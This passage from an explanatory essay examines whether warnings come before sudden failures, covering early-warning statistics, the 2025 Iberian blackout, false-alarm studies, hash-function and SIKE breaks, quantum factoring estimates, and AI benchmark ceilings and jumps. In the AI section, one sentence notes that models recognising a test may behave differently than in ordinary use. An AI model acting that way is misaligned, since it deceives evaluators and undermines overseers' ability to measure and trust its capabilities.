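Here *x* is the distance from the usual state, *ε* is a random shock, and *φ* is the persistence, meaning the share of the distance that remains after one step. If the shocks have variance *σ*², the variance of *x* is

*σ*²/(1 − *φ*²).

At a persistence of 0.5 this is 1.33*σ*², and at 0.9 it is 5.26*σ*², about four times as much.

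| Persistence | Share of a disturbance left after five steps | Variance compared with persistence of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 1 |
| 0.7 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 3.9 |
| 0.95 | 77% | 7.7 |

Most of the increase in variance comes late. Variance rises by only about half as persistence goes from 0.5 to 0.7. Small changes are also hard to detect in a short record. With 50 measurements, an estimate of a persistence of 0.5 is typically wrong by about 0.12, so an apparent rise to 0.6 could easily be chance. Variance can also rise because the shocks get larger. If they double in size, variance quadruples even though the system recovers as quickly as ever, so analysts usually look for a rise in persistence as well.

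A sudden shock gives no such signal. A hard enough blow can knock the ball out of a deep bowl whose shape has not changed. Lenton (2011), a review of these methods for climate tipping points, notes that transitions caused purely by random fluctuations come without warning, unlike gradual approaches to a tipping point. A lightning strike or a well-planned cyberattack on a healthy power grid would be a similar shock.

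### Testing only the systems that collapsed

Researchers often test these indicators by taking a system that collapsed and looking for slowing down in the earlier data. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, showed how this can make an indicator look better than it is. They simulated an animal population that dies out if it falls below a critical size. They held all the conditions constant, so the population was never approaching a tipping point, but in 266 runs a string of chance events wiped it out anyway. (The paper gives the total number of runs as 20,000 in one place and 1,000 in another, so it is unclear how rare this was.)

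The researchers then measured whether variance and persistence had been rising before each of the 266 collapses. In many cases the trend was significantly stronger than in the other runs, although the underlying risk had not changed. When a population is strongly pulled back to its normal size, it can collapse only through a quick streak of bad luck. During that streak, successive measurements resemble each other and lie far from the average, much as they would if recovery were slowing down.

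When the warnings appeared, these populations were still more likely to recover than to collapse, so the warnings shouldn't count as successful even though the populations did later collapse. *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013), a follow-up paper, adds that any unusually large swing produces the same rise in variance, whether or not a collapse follows.

Boettiger and Hastings compare the mistake to one made in a Californian criminal case, *People v. Collins*. An expert calculated that the chance of a random person matching the offender's description was less than 1 in 12 million, and the lower courts convicted someone who matched. But several people in a large city might fit an unlikely description, and the state's supreme court reversed the decision in 1968. Similarly, an indicator that appears before most collapses may also appear many times when no collapse follows,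 as happened with the pumping station's good sensor.

Boettiger and Hastings also fitted a specific model of an approaching tipping point to the data and got no false warnings in the 266 cases. They caution that such models can have the same bias. To solve this, they prefer to repeat experiments under controlled conditions and count every run, which is possible with a laboratory population but not with a national power grid.

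Power engineers have tested the indicators on grids. In 2012, Eduardo Cotilla-Sanchez, Paul Hines and Christopher Danforth reported signs of slowing down in measurements taken before the blackout of western North America on 10 August 1996. They also tested the method on simulated grids, but their only real example was a single day, chosen because the grid had failed. In 2014, Goodarz Ghanavati, Hines and colleagues calculated how several small model grids should behave and found that slowing down sometimes appears only when the grid is very close to collapse. The variance of the voltage was a more consistent early sign of voltage collapse. Neither paper shows how often the indicators would give false alarms over years of normal operation, which an operator would need to know before relying on them.

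In 2023, Duncan O'Brien and colleagues tested a range of early-warning indicators on plankton records from lakes around the world, including lakes without an abrupt change. Most did no better than chance, and a newer machine-learning method also performed poorly. Few of the abrupt changes looked like true tipping points in the first place. The indicators may work better on power grids, where sensors take many measurements a second, far more than anyone can collect from a lake. But the extra data help only if the grid fails gradually enough for the signal to appear.

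### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all their power. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. Its *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) describes the blackout as Europe's most severe in over 20 years and the first caused by excess voltage. Warning signs had appeared on the grid that morning, and operators had acted on them.

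The most obvious warnings before the Iberian blackout were two *oscillations*, in which power swung back and forth between parts of the grid. According to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*, the first lasted from 12:03 to 12:08 and mainly affected Spain and Portugal, with a swing about every 1.6 seconds. The second, from 12:19 to 12:22, was a slower swing across continental Europe. Operators in Spain and France followed a procedure they had agreed in advance. Gouverneur's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal* lists the measures as switching on more lines, reducing the flow of power between the two countries and holding the flow on a direct-current link at a fixed level. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, says the last measure had proved highly effective over the years.

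ENTSO-E concludes that the measures damped the oscillations but also raised the voltage. With more lines in service and less power going to France, each line carried less power, and lightly loaded high-voltage lines tend to raise the voltage. Operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors, devices that lower the voltage, because voltage had dropped at times during the oscillations. They had to switch the reactors by hand, and at 12:32 only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected.

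By then the grid looked calmer, with no notable oscillations and the main network's voltage below 420 kilovolts, under Spain's limit of 435. Then, at 12:32:57, excess voltage disconnected a transformer near Granada that was delivering 355 megawatts from wind and solar plants. Over the next 21 seconds, other plants supplying about 1,650 megawatts disconnected. Some of these plants had been holding the voltage down, so the voltage rose further and more plants disconnected. The whole system had collapsed by 12:33:24.

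The first oscillation came 30 minutes before the collapse, and the second ended 11 minutes before it. That was enough time to switch lines and reduce exports. After the Granada transformer disconnected, operators had 27 seconds, too little time to reconnect the reactors by hand. The automatic defences activated, but they cut off customers to make up for lost generation, which could not stop a blackout caused by excess voltage.

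The operators' measures probably made the voltage problem worse, though ENTSO-E says the voltage stayed within its operating range afterwards. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from the British energy research centre UKERC, also says the agreed procedure had this effect. But both sources give several other causes, including that some conventional power stations did less than they should have to control the voltage and that Spanish rules did not require renewable plants to adjust to it. The findings also do not show that leaving the oscillations alone would have been safer. An electrical engineer quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Final blackout report by European operators* (2026) considers the oscillations' exact role in the blackout unclear.

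In its *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), the American power research institute EPRI doubts that the measures worked even against the oscillations. It argues that the oscillations kept returning because operators had treated the symptoms, and it estimates that damping was close to zero. Two Spanish power companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for this work, and both own power stations whose role in voltage control is disputed. The damping estimate is weak evidence because EPRI made it for the period of the oscillations, when damping would naturally be poor. EPRI's argument about the underlying cause is stronger, although the two main oscillations were of different kinds.

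The oscillations were a weak signal of a blackout. Agora Energiewende, a German think tank, notes that the second kind of oscillation occurred again on 1 May without any reported loss of generation. Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025) records a small one at 10:30 on the day of the blackout that had no effect on the system. According to a section of the final report, reproduced in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026), none of the oscillations met any criterion on Europe's scale for classifying grid incidents. Even the final voltage surge did not count as a voltage violation in Spain, because it lasted 16 seconds and the scale requires more than 30. The scale is for reporting incidents and does not control the grid, but a trigger with the same time limit would not have gone off.

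Signs of poor voltage control were more relevant. EPRI describes large, rapid voltage swings throughout the morning and more than 100 manual switching actions that affected the voltage. A generator had become unavailable the night before, and nobody replaced it. The number of scheduled power stations that could control voltage was the lowest recorded in 2025. That number could have given many hours of warning, and an alarm set at that level would have gone off at most once or twice in the year.

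But the right measurement is easy to choose afterwards. If an operator tracks 100 unrelated quantities that vary at random, there is about a 57% chance on any given day in late April that at least one will be at its lowest level of the year so far. The number of voltage-controlling stations was a better candidate than most because engineers already knew why it mattered. A warning less dramatic than the oscillations did point to the right problem. According to UKERC, the Spanish operator had identified the gap in the rules for renewable plants and was waiting for regulators to approve a change.

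WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the final report as saying that the owners of some plants that disconnected before the blackout had no fault recordings. The panel therefore could not determine why those plants had disconnected, and the reasons may never become clear.

### Counting false alarms

The record of public warnings about health and the environment has a similar problem, because people remember some false alarms and forget others. In the European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2013), Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner reviewed 88 cases that somebody had called false alarms and concluded that only four really were false alarms. These concerned the sweetener saccharin, irradiated food, a maize disease and the swine flu outbreak of 1976, which did not involve a technology.

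Four of the 88 cases (less than 5%) were false warnings, but the share among all warnings could be higher. The researchers found their cases by searching the literature on science policy and interviewing experts on regulation. They had no list of all the warnings that regulators received, so they could not calculate what share proved false. This method was also likely to miss warnings that people investigated and quietly dropped.

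The result also depends on what counts as a false alarm. The review counted only cases in which governments had regulated something harmless. This excluded wrong warnings that never led to regulation, and cases that scientists had not yet settled. That is reasonable for judging whether regulators overreact, but a planner who has to investigate every warning also spends time on the excluded ones. The review gives good reason to distrust lists of supposed false alarms, since most of the cases on them did not hold up.

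Air traffic control gives a better count, because computers record every alert. A *conflict alert* warns the controller that two aircraft seem likely to come too close. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) compared 607 of these alerts at 22 American facilities with radio recordings. Controllers did not respond to 62% of the alerts at centres handling aircraft en route, or to 44% at those handling aircraft near airports. In 67% of the cases where they did respond, they had acted before the alert.

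The researchers estimated that 81–87% of conflict alerts were a nuisance. Adding the alerts that got no response to those that came after the controller had acted gives almost exactly this range. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) put the share of unnecessary alerts at 62% en route and 44% near airports. These figures are lower because they include only the alerts that got no response, and so treat an alert as useful even if the controller had already dealt with the problem.

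Both estimates count alerts rather than quiet periods, so neither is a false-alarm rate in the sense used for the pumping station. In most nuisance alerts, the computer correctly detected that the aircraft's paths met the criteria for an alert, but the controller learned nothing new. To reduce such alerts, engineers would have to account for what controllers already know, which better radar alone would not do.

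None of the alerts without a response led to an official error, which suggests that controllers were usually right to ignore them. But there were only about 270 to 380 of these alerts, so the true error rate could still be as high as about 1%. Even a much lower rate could matter in a system that produces very many alerts. An alert sounded shortly before an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025.

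### Whether people stop responding

Many forecasters fear that false alarms lead people to ignore real ones. *False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023), a briefing note on public warnings, describes this as a long-standing belief. Allendoerfer and colleagues also thought that frequent nuisance alerts might desensitise controllers, but did not measure whether this had happened.

Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) used radar data on 495 conflict alerts to examine whether false alerts made air traffic controllers less responsive to real ones. They judged 45% of the alerts false, with rates from 28% to 58% across centres. Controllers at the centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that they missed more real alerts or responded to them more slowly. Controllers could watch the aircraft on radar, so they did not have to rely on the alerts alone,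 and they often changed an aircraft's course before the alert.

Hurricane warnings also give people some time to check the evidence. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter studied residents of South Carolina in 1996, when officials ordered evacuations for Hurricane Bertha and, less than two months later, Hurricane Fran. Both storms went to North Carolina instead. They found that the first false alarm had little effect on whether people left the second time. Residents could follow each storm's path on the news, and many judged the danger for themselves.

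Tornadoes leave much less time, and the evidence on false tornado warnings conflicts. In the study that linked false warnings to tornado casualties, an increase of one standard deviation in the share of false warnings went with 12–29% more deaths, which suggests a fairly large effect. The study did not measure how people responded to warnings, so other differences between areas may explain part of the result.

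Joseph Trainor and colleagues (2015) found that people in American counties with more false tornado warnings were less likely to say they had taken protective action. But JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto (2019) found no such relationship in four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States. About three in four American tornado warnings were false at the time, but their respondents thought the warnings were more accurate than that. In both studies, people's estimates of how often warnings were false were not clearly related to the actual rate in their county. If people don't notice how often warnings are false, they seem unlikely to learn to ignore them.

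Surveys also have a weakness, because people may not remember or honestly report what they did. Still, the evidence does not support a general rule that a few false alarms destroy trust. False alarms seem most likely to reduce trust when people hear a warning often, cannot check it and have to act quickly. People seem to tolerate many false alarms when they can see the danger themselves or learn why an earlier warning was wrong.

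IFATCA (2025), the international federation of air traffic controllers, reports that nuisance alerts have led some air traffic services to turn off safety systems completely. Allendoerfer and colleagues recommended less drastic changes. Alerts would become more noticeable as the danger grew, and controllers could temporarily silence an alert, which would sound again if the situation got worse.

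## Whether small failures come before large ones

A planner can reduce false alarms by choosing a better signal, but no signal helps if no smaller failures come before the large one. Turner, Corcoran and the nuclear regulators studied systems with many parts, in which faults can combine in many ways without causing disaster. In cryptography, the science of protecting information with mathematics, two widely used schemes weakened publicly over more than a decade, while a promising newer one that had seemed sound became useless in a weekend.

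### Two hash functions that weakened over years

A *hash function* turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, which serves as the file's fingerprint. When someone signs a contract electronically, the computer signs the fingerprint. Two files with the same fingerprint are called a *collision*. If an attacker can make a harmless file and a harmful one that collide, a signature on the first is also valid for the second.

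The hash function SHA-1 produces fingerprints of 160 bits. If it had no weaknesses, an attacker would have to try about 2^80 files to find two with the same fingerprint. Cryptographers count any quicker method as an attack, even if it is impractical to carry out. They can therefore publish a weakness years before anyone can use it.

MD5, a hash function from 1991, went through several such stages. In 1996 Hans Dobbertin found a collision in its central component, and in 2004 Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues produced collisions in the full function. In 2008 another group used about 200 PlayStation 3 game consoles to forge a certificate that would have let them impersonate almost any secure website. In 2012, 16 years after Dobbertin's result, analysts discovered Flame, a spying program found mainly in the Middle East, whose makers had used an MD5 collision to disguise it as Microsoft software.

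SHA-1 dates from 1995, and the first theoretical attack on it came in 2004. In *First Collision for Full SHA 1* (2017), Stevens and colleagues produced the first collision, two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 fingerprint. ComplexDiscovery's *SHA-1 Collision Attacks are Now Actually Practical and a Looming Danger* puts the cost at $110,000 of rented computing power and notes that the collision came three years earlier than cryptographers had expected.

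The two files in that collision had to start the same way, which limited what an attacker could do with them. A *chosen-prefix collision* is more dangerous because the attacker can start from two different documents, such as two people's identity records. In *From Collisions to Chosen-Prefix Collisions*, Leurent and Peyrin (2019) reduced the work of finding one from 2^77.1 operations to between 2^66.9 and 2^69.4, a factor of 200 to 1,200. The following year they carried out the attack and forged an identity certificate for PGP, a system for encrypting email. Cryptomathic, a security company, reports that they estimated the cost at $75,000. In *SHA-1 is a Shambles* (2020), they concluded that SHA-1 signatures now offer "virtually no security in practice".

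Hash functions can fail by degrees because attacks gradually get cheaper as mathematicians find better methods and computing costs fall. Each published result shows roughly how much further the cost has to fall before an attack is practical. But the public record can be incomplete. When Marc Stevens examined the Flame malware, he found that its makers had used a version of the MD5 attack that no academic had published. People who followed the research knew MD5 was unsafe but could not have known how far Flame's makers had got.

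### How SIKE fell in an hour

SIKE was a method, based on a protocol called SIDH, for two computers to agree on a secret key over a public connection. It was designed to resist attack by quantum computers. On 5 July 2022 the American standards agency NIST advanced SIKE to the fourth round of its competition to choose such methods. On 30 July a link to Castryck and Decru's *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* appeared on NIST's discussion forum. Their program recovered the secret key of the smallest proposed version of SIKE in about an hour on one processor core. Sutherland's *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH* (2022) gives times of about 2, 8 and 20 hours for the larger versions.

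The best general attack known until then needed a number of steps proportional to the fourth root of a large prime number. The prime has 434 bits in the smallest version, so that attack would have taken about 2^108 steps. A processor core performs roughly 2^43 basic operations in an hour, so one paper had reduced the work by a factor of more than 2^60. By comparison, public research took 13 years to reduce the work of finding a SHA-1 collision from about 2^80 operations to about 2^63, a factor of 2^17.

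Larger keys would not have helped much. The largest version of SIKE was about 2^79 times harder to break than the smallest under the old attack, but took only 20 times as long to break under the new one. A wide safety margin gives people time if attacks improve gradually, but SIKE's margin came from a formula that no longer applied under the new attack.

The mathematics behind the attack was already known. Each of the two computers using SIKE reveals what its secret calculation does to certain points on a curve, because the other computer needs this information to finish its own calculation. The Quantum Insider's *Post-Quantum Safe Algorithm Candidate Cracked in an Hour on a PC* reports that Castryck and Decru combined this information with a theorem Ernst Kani published in 1997. The theorem describes when a more complicated object, made by "gluing" two curves together, will split apart again.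 The attacker guesses a small part of the secret, checks whether the object splits as it should for a correct guess, and moves on to the next part.

Kani's theorem was 14 years older than SIDH, which dates from 2011. The attack needed only someone who knew both subjects and saw the connection. It didn't depend on new machines or cheaper computers, and an outsider could not have predicted it by measuring anything. A second team found a similar attack independently, according to *A Direct Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*, although one of its members had been working with Castryck and Decru on a loosely related project.

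SIKE's long record without a break was less reassuring than it seemed. Experts had studied the problem for a decade, and a year before the attack Craig Costello published "The case for SIKE: a decade of the supersingular isogeny problem" (cited in *The Castryck-Decru Attack on SIDH*, 2022). But a scheme with a 24% chance of being broken each year would still survive 11 years about one time in 20.

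In a later talk, Castryck and Decru listed earlier partial attacks, including one against variants of the scheme with unbalanced parameters and another against computers that reuse their keys. The first used the same extra information as the later break, so in hindsight it looks like a precursor. At the time, defenders of SIKE could correctly reply that its parameters were balanced and that it had a protection for reused keys. Rejecting every scheme with a partial attack on some variant would have meant rejecting many that are still secure.

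David Jao, one of SIKE's inventors, called the weakness "clearly a major blow to SIKE", according to Packet Storm's *Post Quantum Encryption Contender Is Taken Out By Single Core PC*. The practical damage was small because SIKE was still a candidate, and the four algorithms that NIST had already chosen rely on different mathematics. If the same paper had appeared after SIKE was widely adopted, the result would have been a disaster, with just as little warning. Testing a technology before people depend on it can keep a failure small even when it is sudden.

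### Measuring progress towards a quantum computer that breaks codes

A sufficiently large quantum computer could break RSA, a widely used encryption scheme that relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. People sometimes judge how close this is by the largest number a quantum computer has factored using Shor's algorithm, the method that would break RSA. Experimenters reported factoring 15 in 2001 and 21 in 2012, and they simplified the calculations using what they already knew about the answers. RSA commonly uses 617-digit numbers, so by this measure the danger looks extremely remote.

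The measure is misleading because present quantum computers make too many errors to run a long calculation. In *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, Gidney and Ekerå (2019) assume one error in every 1,000 basic operations. Their formulas imply that factoring a 617-digit number takes about 2.6 billion operations of the most resource-intensive type. At that error rate, a machine without error correction has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of completing even 10,000 operations without an error.

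Error correction combines many *physical qubits*, the quantum equivalent of bits, into one more reliable *logical qubit*. It helps only if the physical qubits are good enough to begin with. For the surface code, the type of error correction that Gidney and Ekerå use, the physical error rate has to be below about 1%. Otherwise, adding qubits introduces more errors than it removes. A common approximation for the error rate of a logical qubit is

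0.1 × (*p*/0.01)^((*d* + 1)/2).

Here *p* is the physical error rate and *d* is the code's *distance*, a measure of its size. Each logical qubit needs about 2*d*² physical qubits. If *p* is 0.001, increasing *d* by two makes logical errors ten times rarer, so reliability improves much faster than the machine grows.

Any phone can instantly factor a 32-bit number, which has at most ten digits. By Gidney and Ekerå's formulas, a quantum computer would need about 96 logical qubits to do it, and a code distance of about 17 would be enough, which makes roughly 55,000 physical qubits. A 617-digit number needs about 6,190 logical qubits and a distance of about 27. That makes roughly 9 million physical qubits, about 160 times as many, before adding the space needed to prepare and move data. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026) reports that current machines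 have hundreds to a few thousand physical qubits. The quantum factoring record could therefore remain trivial until machines are more than ten times larger than today's, and by then much of the lead time would be gone.

The error rate is a better gauge. By the same approximation, a logical qubit reliable enough to break RSA needs about 12 times as many physical qubits at an error rate of 0.5% as at 0.1%, so reducing errors by a factor of five is about as much progress as building a machine 12 times larger. In 2024 Google reported a logical qubit whose error rate fell by about half each time the distance increased by two. This was important evidence that error correction could work at larger scales, but it left the factoring record unchanged.

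Planners can also follow published estimates of the machine required. In 2019, Gidney and Ekerå estimated that it would need 20 million physical qubits. Gidney's *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (2025) reduced that number at least twentyfold with the same assumptions about the hardware. Two recent papers give lower estimates by assuming different hardware. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) relies on a more efficient type of error correction, and *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) uses qubits that naturally suppress one of the two main types of error. A 2021 estimate by Élie Gouzien and Nicolas Sangouard has the fewest qubits of all, but their machine would need a special quantum memory and take about half a year to finish the calculation.

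| Estimate for 2048-bit RSA | Physical qubits | Running time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | Flat grid, each qubit connected to its neighbours |
| Gouzien and Sangouard, 2021 | 13,436 | 177 days | Processor with a separate quantum memory |
| Gidney, 2025 | Under 1 million | Under a week | Same as in 2019 |
| *The Pinnacle Architecture*, 2026 | About 100,000 | Almost a month | Each qubit connected to ten others, some far away |
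| *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, 2026 | 22,593 | 3.14 days | Cat qubits |

The lowest estimates from each year don't form a reliable trend, because one team may have assumed better hardware than another. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026), a paper from Google, therefore compares only estimates with similar assumptions. It also estimates that about half a million qubits could break the 256-bit elliptic-curve keys that protect cryptocurrencies. This means elliptic-curve keys might be broken before RSA keys, and someone who watched only factoring records would miss it.

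Even the comparable estimates can change abruptly. If the number of qubits in the largest machine doubled every two years, a twentyfold reduction in the number required would bring the danger almost nine years closer. Algorithms improve through new ideas, as the attack on SIKE did, so planners can't assume that the number required will fall smoothly.

Researchers may also stop publishing these estimates as the danger gets closer. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson warned in late 2025 that they would do so at some point, to avoid helping attackers, and that some might have stopped already. American physicists similarly began to withhold papers on nuclear fission in 1940. Two years later the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that the leading names had disappeared from the journals and wrote to Stalin that the United States was probably working on a bomb.

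Several estimates appeared in 2026, so publication has not stopped altogether. But if researchers did stop publishing, a planner who records only the latest estimate would see no change and might conclude that progress had stalled. It would be safer to also track who is publishing and to treat an unexplained silence as a reason for concern. That still wouldn't reveal a secret government project whose members had never published.

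### AI tests that reach their ceiling

AI developers have many more measurements than quantum engineers, but the tests can become too easy. For example, METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. If a model completes nearly all the longest tasks, METR can tell only that its time horizon is longer than those tasks. In May 2026, METR added a warning about measurements above 16 hours to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, along with its result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

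The choice of tasks also matters below the ceiling. When METR expanded its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 rose from 137 minutes to 214, although the model was the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation of the analysis, but that a plausible error in the human times could change the time horizons by a factor of 2.3. METR's trend is therefore more trustworthy than its figure for any one model, but a trigger set at a particular level depends on that figure.

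A tenfold increase on METR's scale may not represent the same amount of progress at every point. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. A model could therefore go from 3 minutes to 30 with a fairly small improvement, while going from 30 minutes to five hours would take a much larger one. An apparent jump from 3 minutes to 30 might reflect the scale more than an improvement in the model.

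METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models kept improving quickly on tasks where a computer can check the answer, but did worse on tasks that call for judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from company data that the tasks AI can handle in real research are much shorter than the benchmarks suggest. These findings are a good reason not to read a time horizon as a forecast of when AI will replace researchers. They are less reassuring about cyberattacks, because an attacker can often check at once whether something worked.

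The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks that skill separately, and its estimates have quickly gone out of date. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Someone planning a year ahead would have expected tasks about three times as long under the first estimate and six times as long under the second. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* says it is unclear whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

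AISI's test has the same problem as METR's. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even though AISI limits how much text a model can process during each task. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon, so it keeps the limit despite knowing that it understates what they can do.

Some jumps in capability also happen between versions of the same model. AISI received a later version of Mythos Preview, which became the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks on company networks. A government that tested each model only once could miss an improvement like this.

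### A jump on ARC-AGI-3

The clearest recent jump was on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. Players have to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. People can solve all the games, but the best AI model scored about 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. On 3 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Both models used the foundation's standard *harness*, the software that connects a model to the games.

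Astra also scored 99.9%, but with a different harness that lets it keep its hidden reasoning between moves. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared this figure with the 7.8% that OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had scored on the standard harness. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described tripling GPT-5.6 Sol's score without changing the model. Even on the standard harness, Astra's score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning ARC Prize allowed it.

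The rise from 0.5% to 62.7% is still large on a like-for-like comparison. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored about 30% on 24 July, so anyone who noticed would have had six weeks' warning.

Steady improvement can produce a rise like this if a model must get every step of a long task right, such as a puzzle that takes 50 steps.

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of completing the puzzle |
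|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 8% |
| 97.5% | 28% |
| 99% | 61% |

The model's error rate roughly halves from each row to the next, but someone who looked only at completed puzzles would see almost no successes and then a sudden jump. ARC-AGI-3 has a different scoring rule, so this is an analogy and does not explain Astra's result. Still, the analogy suggests that testers should measure errors on individual steps as well as completed tasks. Quantum engineers similarly track error rates before their machines can factor anything useful.

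Another possible reason for sudden success is that, as ARC Prize now thinks, a leading model usually plays a game about as efficiently as a person once it understands how the game works. ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more moves than people even after it learned to solve the games, but with the more favourable harness, Astra used fewer moves than the typical person on 96% of levels. If understanding comes all at once, even a detailed record of earlier failures may give little warning. The games have fixed rules and clear goals, though, so a jump there does not prove that the same will happen in less orderly work.

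### A steady average

Broader measures show a much smaller jump. The *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale, and Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by about 14 points a year, starting with OpenAI's o1-mini at about 137. On that trend, the best score should have reached about 164 by September 2026. Lee reports a score of 166 for Astra in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. ARC Prize called Astra a "noticeable step-function change", but its score on Epoch's index was only about two points above the trend, well within the usual uncertainty for a single score.

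Both descriptions can be true, because an index can rise steadily while the skills it averages jump suddenly. If an index averages 20 skills and a different one goes from 0 to 100 each month, the index rises by five points every month. A planner could predict the index perfectly without knowing when AI would acquire the one skill that mattered. Epoch's method is more complicated than a simple average, but it can hide jumps in a similar way. Astra scored 170 on Epoch's mathematics index but 164 on its software index, where it was behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

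Progress on smaller tests can be uneven. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of games at the basic difficulty. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* looks at how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Its researchers had predicted a time horizon of about 30 minutes by the end of the decade, and now think Astra has probably reached 15 to 40 minutes. But an earlier edition of *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that models struggled to learn from experience in a complex board game.

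The index has not always been steady either. The best score barely moved in the year after GPT-4's release in March 2023. Progress sped up with the first models trained to reason at length, which is when the straight-line trend began. An analyst who had extended the earlier trend would have badly underestimated progress over the next two years. A steady index helps with planning general measures, such as how often to test, but it is a poor basis for deciding when a particular protection must be ready.

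Models that recognise a test may behave differently in it than in ordinary use, which further weakens the evidence from all these measurements.

Public scores also leave out models that companies have not released. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and estimated that, by October 2026, the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times and says the evidence included three unreleased models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks someone who saw only the public models could reasonably have concluded that the pace had not changed, apart from one step up at Claude Mythos. Anthropic removed much of the supporting evidence from the published report, so outsiders cannot check the estimate.

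## Whether organisations act on the warnings they get

Even when someone recognises smaller, earlier failures as warnings, the people in charge have to act on them, which usually means spending money or accepting a delay while the technology still seems to work. Two especially influential explanations of why they often fail to act come from a sociologist's study of NASA and from experiments on how people react to lucky escapes.

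### How a warning becomes normal

The American sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying the records of the *Challenger* disaster. She concluded in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that NASA's managers had mostly followed the safety rules, but that their idea of an acceptable risk had changed. She called this the *normalisation of deviance*. Many people had believed after the disaster that the managers knowingly broke the rules to keep to their schedule.

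The process begins when a part behaves in a way its designers did not expect. Engineers investigate and find a reason to think it is still safe. The next flight succeeds, and they come to expect the odd behaviour. When something slightly worse happens, they compare it with the new standard instead of the original design. Each decision can look careful, but together they lead the organisation to accept behaviour far from what the designers expected.

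Suppose an organisation accepts any amount of wear on a part as long as nothing has broken. Each new record for wear then becomes the new limit, and the organisation won't stop until the wear causes an accident.

Vaughan also explained why the people involved did not notice the change. Some signals were mixed, because undamaged flights followed damaged ones. Others were weak, because the conditions that had caused them seemed unlikely to return. Once damage became common, people saw it as routine.

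Her term is now popular with engineers. Hoske (2013), in *Lessons, opportunities from NASA*, reports that the former astronaut Mike Mullane used it to explain *Challenger*. But it is harder to apply before an accident than after one, because engineers often learn that an unexpected behaviour really is harmless, and from the outside this looks much the same as normalising it. A useful test is whether they understand the cause well enough to say how bad the behaviour could get. If their main argument is that nothing has gone wrong so far, they are probably normalising it.

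### Experiments on lucky escapes

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley of Georgetown University looked for a similar effect in individual decisions. They use "near miss" only for cases in which chance prevented a failure. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), they asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager. The manager's mission succeeded in one version of the story, escaped failure by luck in another, and failed in a third. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, but rated the manager whose mission failed significantly differently.

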